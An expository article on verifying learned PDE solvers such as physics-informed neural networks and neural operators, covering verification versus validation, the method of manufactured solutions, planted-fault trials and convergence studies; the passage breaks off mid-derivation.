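# Verifying learned solvers when the right answer is known only in special cases

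## What it means to say that a solver is right

A learned solver is a trained model, usually a neural network, that returns approximate solutions to some class of mathematical problems. Training determines how it gets from question to answer, so nobody can simply read its method off the model, as they could with a conventional solver in which a person wrote every step. Much of the work concerns differential equations, which scientists use to describe heat, moving fluids, waves and other things that change. Learned solvers are appealing partly because a trained network can sometimes return in a few milliseconds a solution that takes a conventional program seconds.

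It is hard to establish whether a solver's answers are right, because people want solvers for problems that have no known answer to compare against. A solver can be tested on problems with known answers, but that leaves the question of what success there implies about the other problems. Numerical analysts, who study computed approximations, faced this question about conventional solvers long before neural networks, and they have separate names for several things that the word "right" can mean.

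### Heat in a bar

Picture a thin metal bar with insulated sides. Somebody warms it in the middle, then holds both ends at zero degrees. Write T(x, t) for the temperature at position x and time t. Heat flows from hot to cold, and the heat equation turns that into a relation between rates of change:

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

The left side is the rate at which the temperature at a point changes. The right side compares that temperature with the average of its close neighbours on either side, and is negative where the point is hotter, so the point cools. The constant α, the diffusivity, depends on the metal. The equation is called a partial differential equation, or PDE, because it involves rates of change in both time and position. It has infinitely many solutions, and the starting temperatures along the bar and the conditions at its ends determine which one applies.

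For a few starting profiles, that solution is a short formula. Suppose the bar has length 1 and diffusivity 1, in suitable units, and its starting temperature follows half a sine wave, with 100 degrees in the middle and zero at the ends. Then T(x, t) = 100 sin(πx) e^(−π²t), and at time 0.1 the middle of the bar is at 37.271 degrees. If the alloy changes partway along the bar, or a torch moves up and down it, there is usually no such formula, so people turn to a solver.

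Christopher Roy, in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, works through one of the simplest solvers. The program stores the temperature only at points Δx apart and times Δt apart. At each step it adds the temperatures of a point's two neighbours, subtracts twice the point's own temperature, multiplies the result by αΔt/(Δx)², and adds that to the point's temperature. The difference between the computed temperatures and the exact solution is the discretisation error, and Roy shows by algebra that the scheme's leading error terms are proportional to Δt and to (Δx)². Halving Δx and quartering Δt should therefore divide both terms by four. On the sine-wave bar, ten intervals and a time step of 0.005 give 36.654 degrees in the middle at time 0.1, which is 0.62 too low. Twenty intervals and a time step of 0.00125 give 37.119 degrees, which is 0.15 too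 low, or about a quarter of the earlier error.

### Solvers that learn

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, takes a position and a time and returns a temperature. Training adjusts its parameters to shrink two penalties together. One is for missing the known temperatures at the start and at the ends. The other is for the residual, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation, which for the bar is ∂T/∂t − α ∂²T/∂x². Training requires no solved examples. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced the method in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (2017) and tried it on Burgers' equation, a simple relative of the equations of fluid flow whose solutions develop a very steep front. They gave the network 100 points on the starting line and the boundary and 10,000 points inside. After about a minute of training on one graphics card, its answer differed from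 the exact one by 0.067 per cent in root mean square over the whole domain. A PINN of this kind solves only one problem, so it has to be trained again for each new starting profile.

A neural operator learns the whole family. For the bar, a researcher would compute solutions for a large number of starting profiles with a conventional program and train the network on the pairs. The network then takes a new profile and returns the solution directly. Kovachki, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Operator*, trained several such networks on problems that include two-dimensional fluid flow. On a 256 × 256 grid, the best known of them, the Fourier neural operator, took 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the conventional program that generated its training data. When it learned the entire evolution of the flow, its error was under 1 per cent at a Reynolds number of 20 and 8 per cent at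 200 (a higher Reynolds number means that the fluid's momentum matters more and its stickiness less). These errors are averages over new inputs from the same random source as the training inputs, so a user with a different sort of problem has to justify them separately.

PINNs and neural operators tend to fail at different stages. In their survey *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the typical failures of PINNs to the training of each network, where the two penalties conflict and a low average penalty can hide a local violation. A network for the bar could satisfy the heat equation nearly everywhere and still predict a temperature above zero at one end. Neural operators typically fail later, when they are used on shapes, grids or ranges of inputs that differ from those in the training data. Dai and colleagues stress that methods that do well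 inside the training range may fail outside it without warning.

### Verification and validation

Engineers who simulate physical systems distinguish verification from validation, though the words mean the same thing in ordinary English. Verification is the mathematical question of whether the program solves the chosen equations correctly, and validation is the physical question of whether those were the right equations to choose. Verification has two parts, code verification and solution verification, and the distinction between them matters as much for learned solvers as the one between verification and validation.

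The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines code verification in its glossary as the process of determining how far a program correctly solves the equations of the mathematical model. Code verification needs a problem with a known solution. For the bar, it means running the sine-wave case, comparing the output with the formula, and checking that halving the grid spacing cuts the error fourfold, as theory predicts. The rate at which the error falls is a more sensitive test than its size. Suppose a bug puts one end of the bar half a grid spacing out of place. The temperatures still look sensible and still approach the formula as the grid gets finer, but halving the spacing now only halves the error, which reveals the bug.

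Solution verification estimates the numerical error in one particular output when nobody knows the exact answer. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives the common method, which is to compute the same quantity on several grids and see how the result changes. The sine-wave bar shows why this works, using only the two computed values, 36.654 and 37.119. If the finer run has an error e, the coarser run has an error of about 4e, so the two differ by about 3e. A third of their difference gives an estimated error of 0.155 for the finer run, and the true error is 0.152. The estimate is good because the code is sound and the grids are fine enough for the fourfold rule to hold, which is why code verification comes first. Roy notes that analysts generally do code verification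 once for a given set of program options, but every significantly different simulation needs its own solution verification.

The National Research Council defines validation as determining "the degree to which a model is an accurate representation of the real ..." for its intended uses. For the bar, this means comparing the predicted temperatures with thermometer readings. The measurements should come from conditions like those of the intended use. The validation part of ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) gives the example of a traffic model, which its builders should compare with rush-hour data rather than data from a quiet Sunday morning.

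Real bars lose a little heat through their sides, which the equation above leaves out. If the real bar measures 36.6 degrees in the middle, the coarse run (36.654) matches it closely and the finer run (37.119) looks worse. An engineer who skipped verification would keep the coarse grid and get a wrong prediction for the next bar, where the numerical error no longer cancels the error from the omitted heat loss.

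ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) separates the sources of error in a worked example, a model of a ball flying through air. The model predicts an average range of 86.61 metres, but ten launches averaged 80.26 metres, so it overshoots by 6.35 metres. Solution verification, with time steps from 0.5 down to 0.05 seconds, puts the numerical error at about 2.78 metres, which is the only error a better solver could remove. Uncertainty in the inputs, mostly in the drag coefficient, gives the predictions a standard deviation of 5.89 metres.

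Machine learning uses the word "validation" for something unrelated. Suppose a team building a neural operator for the bar computes 1,200 solved examples, trains on 1,000, uses 100 to choose between network designs, and keeps the last 100 for a final score. Practitioners call the middle batch the validation set and the last one the test set. All 1,200 answers came from another program and nobody has measured a real bar, so in the engineers' sense validation has not begun. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, notes in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that the AI community often uses "validation" for curating data or tuning a model. US device regulations at the time defined it as objective evidence that a product consistently meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The FDA advises manufacturers not to use the word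 for training and tuning when they apply to sell a device.

### Four ways to judge an answer

Code verification, solution verification and validation all need something to compare the solver's answer with, and there are only a few sources for it.

Sometimes the answer is known in advance, either because the problem has a formula for its solution, as the sine-wave bar does, or because somebody chose the answer first and worked out which problem it solves. Numerical analysts call the second kind a manufactured solution. Comparing the solver's output with the known answer gives the exact error at every point. But problems simple enough to have a formula may not test every part of the solver. If one end of the bar is held at zero and the other at 100 degrees, the temperature eventually settles into a straight line. A straight line has no curvature, so the right side of the heat equation is zero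 for any α, and a program with the wrong α passes. Roy gives the same warning about fluids. In the flow between two parallel plates, one of them moving, the velocity profile is a straight line and the whole diffusion term vanishes.

Other answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of computation, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Differential equations fall partly into this class. If a proposed temperature formula gives a residual of exactly zero when substituted into the heat equation, and it meets the initial and boundary conditions, it is the solution. A learned solver never makes the residual exactly zero, though, and how much error a small residual allows depends on the equation. A PINN is also trained to reduce this residual, so a small value at the training points is not independent evidence of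 accuracy.

A trusted numerical method can also supply the reference answer. Raissi and colleagues had no formula available for their second test, a nonlinear form of Schrödinger's equation, so they computed the answer with an established spectral method, using 256 modes and time steps of under two millionths of a unit. The network's answer differed from it by about 0.2 per cent. ASME accepts a highly accurate numerical solution as a reference for code verification, alongside classical formulas and manufactured solutions. Such a reference has its own errors, and somebody has to establish that they are far smaller than the error under study. A trusted method is also useful only on problems it can solve in a reasonable time, which are the problems where a learned solver is needed least. Kovachki and colleagues' operators can still be useful there because they are fast, and a conventional program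 that is practical to run a thousand times may be too slow to run a million times.

The last of the four is observation, the only one that can show that the equation is wrong. But it is a poor test of whether the solver works, because the difference between a prediction and a thermometer reading combines the solver's error with errors in the equation, the inputs and the thermometer.

### What changes when the solver is a neural network

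*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to carry these practices over to scientific machine learning, meaning machine learning used in scientific work. It concentrates on models that learn, improve or speed up simulations of physical systems. The fifth and sixth of its sixteen recommendations deal with verification.

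Code verification of the bar program relied on a theory that predicted how fast the error should fall, a definite way of refining the computation, and an error that kept falling. Jakeman and colleagues find that neural networks fall short on all three. Outside some special classes of problem, nobody has proved how fast a network's error should fall. There is no general procedure for refining a network, that is, for deciding how much wider or deeper to make it as the training data grow. And the error on new problems often stops falling, because training may settle in a poor local minimum or a flat region of the training loss.

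The first of these gaps appears in Kovachki and colleagues' own theory. They prove that for any tolerance, some neural operator of their design meets it. They do not establish how large the error is for a given network size or number of training examples, which a rate test would need. The other two gaps appear in the PINN results for Burgers' equation. With 100 starting and boundary points, Raissi and colleagues report an error of 6.6 per cent for 2,000 interior points, 27 per cent for 4,000, 0.068 per cent for 7,000, 0.22 per cent for 8,000 and 0.067 per cent for 10,000. They fairly point to a general improvement as data increase. But if a conventional program's error rose and fell like this, its author would look for a bug. With a network, the cause could be a bug or an unlucky training run, and these results are not enough to tell which.

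Jakeman and colleagues name Gaussian processes and polynomial chaos expansions (two older statistical ways of approximating a function from samples) and certain operator methods as learned models for which theory supplies a convergence rate to test against. For other models, recommendation 5 offers a substitute. The modeller tests the network on simple manufactured problems, using data kept separate from the training data, and reports how the error changes with a different draw of training examples, a different random starting point for training, more data, and larger networks. They also suggest a way to check the training code. The modeller generates data from a network with randomly chosen parameters, trains a second model on those data, and compares what it recovers with the original. Because the answer is known and a network can represent it, any failure must come from the training or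 the amount of data.

In Recommendation 6, Jakeman and colleagues call for the same tests on realistic benchmark problems that resemble the intended use. They call this solution verification, but the term meant something different for the bar, where the engineer estimated the error of the very run of interest by repeating it on a finer grid. A trained network has no grid whose refinement reliably brings the answer closer, so the modeller tests it on a benchmark instead and has to hope that the errors there resemble those on the problem of interest. Jakeman and colleagues say plainly that the current practice of scoring a trained model on held-out test data is insufficient, because it does not measure how the error depends on the amount of data and the size of the model. They acknowledge that a full study on realistic problems may require too much computation, and in that case they recommend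 at least measuring the error of the configuration that will be used.

How far the stand-in is from the real thing depends on the case, and the second recommendation from Jakeman and colleagues is meant to make that difference explicit. It asks modellers to state four domains, the sets of conditions under which they verify the model, calibrate it (fit its uncertain inputs to observations), validate it and apply it. Their example is the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. In the verification domain, the model predicts the entire state of an ice sheet in cases with simple solutions. In the calibration domain, it has to match the measured surface speed of the glacier in a steady state. In the validation domain, it predicts how fast the grounding line, where the ice lifts off the bed and begins to float, has moved over the last decade. In the application domain, it forecasts the change in the glacier's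 mass in 2100. At each stage the processes get more complicated and the supporting data get scarcer. Exact answers exist only in the verification domain, and in the application domain there is nothing to compare the forecast with. They add that a model trained only on recent calibration data may struggle to predict the ice sheet once conditions have changed.

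## Manufactured solutions in numerical analysis

Numerical analysts can manufacture as many exact answers as they like to verify a solver. Many specialists now regard this technique, the method of manufactured solutions, as the best available test of a program that solves differential equations.

### Choosing the heater to fit the temperature

Take the metal bar again, with both ends at zero degrees, and let a heater warm it steadily along its length. Once the temperature has settled, it satisfies

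−u″ = f

where u(x) is the temperature at position x between 0 and 1, u″ is its second derivative (how sharply the profile bends), and f(x) is the heat supplied at each point, in suitable units. Normally an engineer knows the heater and wants the temperature. To manufacture a solution, the analyst picks a temperature, say u(x) = sin(πx), and asks which heater would produce it. Differentiating twice gives −u″ = π² sin(πx). With that heater the exact temperature is sin(πx), and nobody had to solve an equation to find it.

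The same method works for any equation. An arbitrary function usually won't satisfy the equation, so the analyst applies the equation's operator (all the derivatives and products it combines) to the function and adds the remainder to the equation as a source term. The chosen function then solves the altered equation exactly and supplies its starting and boundary values.

Next the program solves the altered problem on several grids. A simple version stores u at points a distance h apart and, like the earlier heat program, approximates the second derivative from each point and its two neighbours. This three-point scheme gives one equation for each interior point, and the program solves them together. With this particular sine, the relative error is the same at every grid point.

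Suppose a second program has a typo that sets the bar's conductivity to 1.01 instead of 1, so it solves −1.01u″ = f. The two programs' solutions compare with sin(πx) as follows.

| Spacing h | Error of the correct program | Error of the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83% too high | 0.17% too low |
| 0.05 | 0.21% too high | 0.79% too low |
| 0.025 | 0.05% too high | 0.94% too low |
| 0.0125 | 0.01% too high | 0.98% too low |

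On the coarsest grid, the faulty program's error is almost five times smaller than the correct program's. The coarse grid raises the answer by 0.83 per cent and the wrong coefficient lowers it by 0.99 per cent, so the two errors nearly cancel. Refining the grid removes the first error but not the second.

Analysts turn this comparison into a single number. If E₁ is the error on a fine grid, E₂ the error on a coarse one, and r the ratio of the two spacings, the observed order of accuracy is

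p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln r

For the correct program, p is 2.0 at every step, which matches the formal order, the power of h that theory predicts for this scheme. For the faulty program, the error grows at first and then levels off at 0.99 per cent, so p starts negative and climbs towards zero. Roy ranks four criteria for judging a program, from least to most rigorous: an expert's opinion of the output, a check that the error is small, a check that the error shrinks, and a comparison of observed with formal order. The comparison of orders ranks highest because it is the hardest to pass by luck.

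Nonlinear equations need only more algebra. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, works through Burgers' equation, ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − α ∂²u/∂x² = 0, with the choice U = A + sin(x − Ct), a sine wave that sits on a constant A and travels at speed C. Putting U through the left side leaves

Q = −C cos(x − Ct) + [A + sin(x − Ct)] cos(x − Ct) + α sin(x − Ct)

and U exactly solves the equation with Q on the right. Roache then uses the same U for a different equation, with an extra term of the kind found in simple turbulence models, and only Q changes. He also replaces U with sin(t)eˣ, which resembles no real flow, and it serves just as well. Verification concerns only the mathematics, so the temperature or velocity need not be one that could occur.

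For larger systems, symbolic algebra software does the differentiation and writes the source terms as code. Roy describes a test of two flow programs, Premo and Wind, on the Euler equations, which govern frictionless gas flow. The manufactured density, velocities and pressure were sums of sines and cosines, chosen to make the flow supersonic in both directions. On five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points, Premo's observed order settled at the expected 2 and Wind's slightly above it. Roy adds that these were plain square grids and that a more general check would use stretched and skewed ones.

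### Origins

Roache believes that he and Steinberg gave the first systematic account of the method, in 1984. They had used symbolic algebra software to write a program that generated three-dimensional coordinate grids. Its roughly 1,800 lines of dense Fortran were too many for anyone to check by reading, so they checked its rate of convergence to a known answer. Roy credits Oberkampf and Blottner with later coining the term "manufactured solution". In 2000 Salari and Knupp of Sandia National Laboratories in the US published a detailed guide, *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, which they later turned into a book, *Verification of Computer Codes in Computational Science and Engineering*. They argued that the method was needed because programs in daily use had outgrown the standard benchmark problems. In *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in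 Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020), Freno, Carnes and Weirs make the same argument about very fast, chemically reacting gas flows, where the available exact solutions cover only a small part of the range of uses.

Researchers were slow to accept the method. Roache recalls that even senior researchers misunderstood the idea, which sounds circular at first. His 2002 article, also called *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, describes the tests as having a "theorem-like quality" and a definite end point. He argues that once a program has passed a test that exercises every part of it, running it on simpler textbook problems is nearly pointless as verification, though it may still help train users.

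Roache reports that William Rider, an experienced reviewer, objects that the method's source terms are hard to derive, prone to error and a large burden on programming teams. Another drawback, according to Roy, is that the tester usually has to alter the program to accept arbitrary source terms. Roache agrees that the method is a burden but thinks the alternative, a suite of simplified classical problems, may be worse. If a program has 100 combinations of options that need separate tests, a suite of ten such problems would take 1,000 grid studies, while one manufactured solution that exercises every term would take 100.

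The glaciologists who build the Parallel Ice Sheet Model, a program widely used in climate research, run manufactured tests every day to catch mistakes in code changes. The designers of the test solution made it resemble real ice because many glaciologists at the time distrusted both models and verification. Roache considers this realism useful for persuasion but irrelevant to the rigour of the check. Researchers are still extending the method to new kinds of program, as in *Manufactured Solutions for an Electromagnetic Slot Model* (2024).

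### Planted faults

Salari and Knupp also tested the method in a blind trial. Salari had written and verified a program that solved the Navier–Stokes equations, the full equations of viscous flow, for time-dependent flows, both compressible and incompressible. Knupp put faults into the program, and Salari tried to detect them with manufactured solutions, without knowing what Knupp had changed.

Roache reports 21 cases, including a placebo in which Knupp had changed nothing. Several involved something other than the computed solution, such as a wrong time step or a mistake in processing the results. Ten contained errors that would make the answers less accurate, and Salari caught all ten, along with several less serious mistakes. He missed several that Roache calls formal, meaning they do not affect the order of convergence.

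The test compares answers, so it cannot detect a mistake that doesn't change them. Roache gives the example of a mistake in an iterative routine, which approaches its result by repeated correction. If the mistake makes the routine take more steps to reach the same result, the program is slower but just as accurate. Roy adds that the method generally cannot find mistakes that affect only a program's robustness, its ability to handle difficult inputs without breaking down. Salari and Knupp accordingly claim only that the method can find any mistake that affects the order of accuracy.

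Ten faults is a small sample. A method that catches only three-quarters of faults would catch all ten in about one of every eighteen such tests. Knupp also chose the faults by hand, so they may not resemble the ones programmers make by accident.

Freno, Matula and Johnson (2020), in *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation*, ran a smaller, unblinded trial on a very different program. It computes the electric currents that a radio wave sets up in a metal surface, here two square plates joined along an edge and divided into triangles. They manufactured a current from sines and cosines, and the correct program converged at the expected second order. Then they planted four faults. Three were increases of 1 per cent, in the wave number (which fixes the wavelength), the weights used in numerical integration, and a single entry of the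 program's large matrix. The fourth was to take the areas of the triangles from the wrong mesh.

In three of the cases the error stopped shrinking as the mesh got finer, as it did for the bar with the wrong conductivity. With the single wrong matrix entry, the error kept shrinking, but at first order instead of second, so a test that checked only for convergence would have missed the fault. The fault matters less as the mesh gets finer because the entry then corresponds to a point closer to a corner of the plates, where the current vanishes.

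The equation contains a function that gives the influence of the current at one place on the field at another. This function becomes infinite where the two places coincide, and its integrals have no exact formula, so Freno and colleagues replaced it with a manufactured function that is easier to integrate. This lets them test how the program represents the current, but not how it integrates the original function, a test they leave as an open problem.

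The stand-in also left the program's equations with many solutions, and the researchers selected the one closest to the manufactured answer. Selecting it this way might well have hidden faults, which is why the planted ones were needed. A check that takes less computation inserts the exact solution into the program's equations, without solving them, and measures how far they are from balancing. *Code Verification for Practically Singular Equations* (2022) shows that for systems like this one, that check misses some coding errors that a comparison of solutions detects. Roache has a similar reservation about a shortcut by Burg and Murali, in which the program starts from the exact answer and runs for a single iteration. He thinks it may help to locate a bug, but it produces no solution whose accuracy can be measured.

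### What one artificial problem has to do with the others

Engineers don't need to know the temperature under a heater of strength π² sin(πx), but the test result matters for other heaters because of a theorem and a fact about the program.

The theorem concerns the three-point scheme and covers every smooth temperature profile. If one puts the exact temperature into the grid equations, they fail to balance by about (h²/12)u⁗, where u⁗ is the fourth derivative. The equations are linear, so the program's error is itself the solution of the same grid equations, with that imbalance in place of the heater. A uniform heater of strength 1 warms the bar by at most 1/8, at the middle. The error is therefore never more than

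(h²/96) × the largest value of |u⁗|

For the sine at h = 0.1 this comes to 1.01 per cent, and the table shows 0.83 per cent. For another heater the coefficient of h² will differ, but halving h will still divide the error by about four.

The theorem is about the scheme on paper, and the program may contain something else. The program does the same arithmetic on the temperatures whatever the heater, which enters only as a list of numbers on the other side of the equations. A coefficient that is 1 per cent out for the sine is therefore 1 per cent out for a real heater too. So passing the manufactured problem is evidence that the program implements the scheme. Trusting the program on other heaters requires both this evidence and the theorem, and neural networks generally have no such theorem. Some knowledge of how the program is built is also needed, because a program that recognised π² sin(πx)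 and returned a stored sine would pass every test above.

### When the conditions fail

The argument relies on a smooth solution, a grid fine enough for the h² term to dominate the error, a manufactured function that exercises every term of the equation, and an order of accuracy known in advance. If any of these conditions is not met, the test can reject a correct program or accept a faulty one.

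Smoothness is the hardest condition to do without. If the heater is off for the first third of the bar's length and on at strength 1 for the rest, the temperature still has a formula, and its value at the middle is 7/72. On the four grids in the table, the correct three-point program gives answers there that are 2.29 per cent too low, 1.57 too high, 0.68 too low and 0.37 too high. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to h, and it changes sign because the edge of the heater falls at a different place between grid points on each grid. A test that expects the error to fall by a factor of four from one grid to the next would therefore wrongly suggest a bug.

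Shock waves, where pressure and density jump almost instantly, are harder still to test. Roy described them in 2005 as an open research issue, but by 2019 Roache could cite several workarounds. A tester can check the shock-handling code separately on shock problems with exact solutions, assuming it will behave the same once viscosity and other effects are switched on. Woods and Starkey divided the regions of integration to fit the jumps. Even so, nominally second-order methods generally converge at first order where the solution is discontinuous, so a fault that reduces the order from two to one is harder to notice there.

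A grid that is too coarse gives a misleading observed order even for a smooth solution. If sin(πx) is replaced by sin(9πx), which oscillates nine times as fast, the correct program's error is 105, 18, 4.3 and 1.05 per cent as the grid spacing is halved three times. The observed order is 2.5, then 2.1, then 2.03. Analysts call the region where the order has settled the asymptotic range, and they pick slowly varying functions to reach it with less computation.

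On very fine grids, the discretisation error becomes so small that other errors are much larger. Roy's rule is to keep rounding errors, and errors from stopping an iterative routine too early, at least 100 times smaller than the error under study. Roache reports that a team led by Bond used algebra software that wrote the source terms in double precision but their constants in single precision, which corrupted the test until the team found the mistake.

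Functions can also be too simple. With u = x(1 − x), the fourth derivative is zero, so the three-point scheme is exact on every grid and there is no convergence rate to observe. If u is the sum of a function of x and a function of y, the mixed derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y is zero, and a program with an error in a term containing it would still pass. Roy advises choosing the function so that no term in the equation is much larger than the others, which in a viscous flow means a Reynolds number near one. Roache thinks realistic flows often make poor tests because some of their terms are tiny.

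The theoretical order of convergence may be wrong. Pautz applied the method to a radiation transport program and expected third-order convergence, based on an earlier one-dimensional analysis. He found some coding mistakes in the input routines and in the treatment of boundary data. But in several dimensions the overall error converged at second order, and only the average flux reached third. Roache holds that such a mismatch may come from a bug or from the limits of the analysis, and that either way the program is usable and counts as verified at the observed order. This is a weaker result than a match because it doesn't rule out a bug.

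### When nobody knows the answer

The standard tool for solution verification is Richardson extrapolation. Richardson used it to work out the stresses in a masonry dam, with all the arithmetic done by hand. If f₁ is the result on a fine grid, f₂ the result on a coarse one, r the ratio of spacings and p the order, the estimate of the exact answer is

f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1)

The previous section estimated the bar's error as a third of the difference between two runs, which is this formula with r = 2 and p = 2. Adding that estimate to the finer run's 37.119 degrees gives 37.274, and the exact value is 37.271. With three grids, an analyst can also estimate p from the ratio of successive differences.

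Roy says researchers sometimes report the difference between solutions on two grids as the error, and he warns against this. A 5 per cent difference corresponds to an error of about 0.7 per cent if the method is third order and the grid spacing was halved, but about 9 per cent if the method is first order and the spacing was reduced by a factor of 1.5.

Extrapolation cannot replace a test against a known answer, as the faulty bar program shows. On the three coarsest grids in the table, its temperatures at the middle are 0.99828, 0.99214 and 0.99061. The differences between them shrink by a factor of four, so the observed order is 2, as it should be. Extrapolation gives 0.99010, which implies an error of 0.05 per cent on the finest of these grids, but the true error is 0.94 per cent. Extrapolation estimates the distance to the value the program is converging to, and the wrong conductivity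 has changed that value.

The formula can also give misleading results for a correct program, because it assumes a smooth solution in the asymptotic range. Roy describes a calculation of the heating on a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound, on grids of 40 × 40, 80 × 80 and 160 × 160 cells. The estimated errors reached 8 per cent on the coarsest grid and about 0.5 per cent on the finest. They fell by the expected factor of four at each refinement except where the flow changed from laminar to turbulent and the heating rose abruptly.

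Even where the assumptions hold, the true answer is as likely to lie above the extrapolated value as below it, so engineers enlarge the error estimate. In 1994 Roache proposed a standard way to do this, the Grid Convergence Index, which multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor. He recommends a factor of 3 when there are only two grids and the order of accuracy is assumed, and 1.25 when three grids confirm the order. Eça and Hoekstra tested the smaller factor on a wide range of flow problems, with at least sixteen grids for each, and it worked well on the finer grids. Roy cautions that no factor is certain to be large enough for solutions far outside the asymptotic range.

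## Testing neural PDE solvers against known and simulated solutions

Passing a manufactured test is evidence of how the bar program behaves under other heaters, because a theorem bounds its error for every smooth temperature profile and the program does the same arithmetic for every heater. Neither reason applies to a physics-informed neural network.

### A new heater means a new training run

To solve −u″ = f with a PINN, a researcher trains a network N to reduce the average of (−N″ − f)² at points along the bar, plus a penalty for temperatures at the ends that differ from zero. Because the heater f is part of this loss, it affects every update to the network's parameters. Changing the heater therefore requires training a new network, which is untested.

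The temperature sin(πx) requires the heater π² sin(πx), and sin(9πx) requires one 81 times as strong. If the network initially returns roughly zero everywhere, its residual penalty starts at about 49 for the slow sine and about 320,000 for the fast one. The penalty for wrong end temperatures is on the same scale for both. Weights for the two penalties that train well on the slow sine may therefore leave the end temperatures almost uncontrolled on the fast one.

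Analysts pick slowly varying functions for manufactured tests to save computation, and rely on the theorem for other functions. Such tests overstate the accuracy of neural solvers. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* that gradient descent fits the slowly varying parts of a solution first.

*Physics-Informed Deep Learning of Rate-and-State Fault Friction* (Rucker and Erickson, 2023) cites proofs that bound the error of PINNs on linear equations, and others that give conditions under which a small training error guarantees a small overall error. But none of these proofs gives an order of accuracy to compare with an observed convergence rate.

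A tester can still measure how the error changes with network size, the amount of data and the random starting point, as Jakeman and colleagues recommend. Huang and colleagues varied the amount of data used to train a Fourier neural operator on Darcy flow, the slow seepage of fluid through a porous material. The operator had to predict the pressure from a map of the material's permeability. They trained it from three random starts at each setting, on four grids from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512, and measured its error against a conventional solver on a grid twice as fine.

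| Training solutions | Error across the four grids |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7–6.0% |
| 250 | 1.6–2.5% |
| 500 | 0.9–1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.58–0.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.44–0.60% |

Increasing the training set from 250 to 500 solutions roughly halved the error, but increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000 cut the error by only about a quarter. The convergence rate never settles, whereas that of a sound conventional program would in the asymptotic range. The error could be levelling off because of the fixed network size, the fixed length of training or a bug, and there is no theorem to help distinguish these causes. Refining the grid made little difference because the error depends mainly on the training data.

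### Manufactured tests of PINNs

Rucker and Erickson wanted to infer the friction on an earthquake fault from how the ground around it moves. Their equations describe waves in elastic rock on one side of a vertical fault, where friction depends on how fast the two sides slide past each other. The key friction parameter varies with depth. Where it is negative, friction weakens as sliding speeds up, and an earthquake can start.

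One test used a manufactured ground displacement of tanh((x + z + ct)/20), where x is the distance from the fault and z the depth, both in kilometres, and c is the wave speed. The friction parameter was −0.005 down to a depth of 12 kilometres and rose to 0.015 at 17. The forces and boundary data were then calculated to make this motion an exact solution. The networks had three layers of 128 units, and every reported error is an average over 50 networks with different random starts.

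The test compared two ways of imposing the initial displacement and velocity. The soft version adds penalties for missing them, and the hard version builds them into the formula for the network's output. With the friction known, the average displacement error was 1.4 per cent for soft and 0.7 per cent for hard. When a second network inferred the friction, the friction error was 30 per cent for soft and 7 per cent for hard. But the soft version had lower training penalties, about an eighth of the hard version's for the wave equation. Without a known answer, a researcher relying on those penalties would have chosen the less accurate version.

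Rucker and Erickson also recomputed the error on finer and finer grids and found that it stayed nearly constant. They used the same trained network each time, so a finer grid only added points at which to compare it with the exact answer. This result shows that they measured the error properly. A test closer to a convergence study would enlarge the network or add training points.

The study is good evidence for the hard version on this problem. It is much weaker evidence about the error on a real fault, where the slip can accelerate suddenly and there are no added forces, so training has a different target. The study also reports averages without the spread across the 50 networks, and a user who trains only one needs to know how much worse than average it could be.

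A manufactured problem can also leave out whatever made the original hard. *Deep Learning for Singular PDEs* (Oulgiht, 2026) studies the equation −u″ = 1/uᵅ, with α between 0 and 1 and u equal to zero at both ends. As u approaches zero near an end, the right side grows without limit. Oulgiht proposes a PINN that is always positive inside the interval and exactly zero at the ends, and gives the residual extra weight where u is small.

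To get a known answer, Oulgiht chooses u = 1 + x(1 − x) and adds the matching source term. This function never drops below 1, so 1/uᵅ never exceeds 1 and the test problem has no singularity. Oulgiht acknowledges this and presents the test as a complement to an experiment that compares solutions of the original equation with a numerical reference. The paper describes both experiments but gives no error values for either.

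The manufactured test is even easier than that suggests. Because the end values are now 1, Oulgiht has to change the network's output formula to 1 + x(1 − x) × S, where S is a positive quantity that the network supplies. A network that returns S = 1 for every x solves the problem exactly. Choosing u = sin(πx) would restore the unbounded term, but a sine has finite curvature, so the added source would have to become infinite at the ends to cancel that term. The real solution has unbounded curvature there, so a faithful test would need a manufactured function with the same property.

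A test case can also be too easy by accident. Huang and colleagues reran a published neural operator called GON on its original test cases. In one heat-conduction case, the mesh was in units a thousand times larger than those of the data, so the heat source nearly vanished and the network only had to interpolate the boundary temperatures. Testing a heat program on a straight-line temperature profile has the same fault.

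### From test problem to training data

Manufactured solutions are also convenient training data because they are exact and take almost no computation to produce. Sojitra and San (2025), in *Method of Manufactured Learning for Solver-free Training of Neural Operators*, credit Hasani and Ward with training on such data for elliptic equations, which describe settled states like the steadily warmed bar. Sojitra and San extend the idea to equations for systems that change over time. They want to save computation and to avoid training on a solver's output, because a network may learn the solver's numerical errors.

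They make a training pair by choosing the answer first. For the heat equation with diffusivity ν, suppose the chosen temperature is u = sin(x) sin(t). Substituting it into ∂u/∂t − ν ∂²u/∂x² leaves

f = sin(x) cos(t) + ν sin(x) sin(t)

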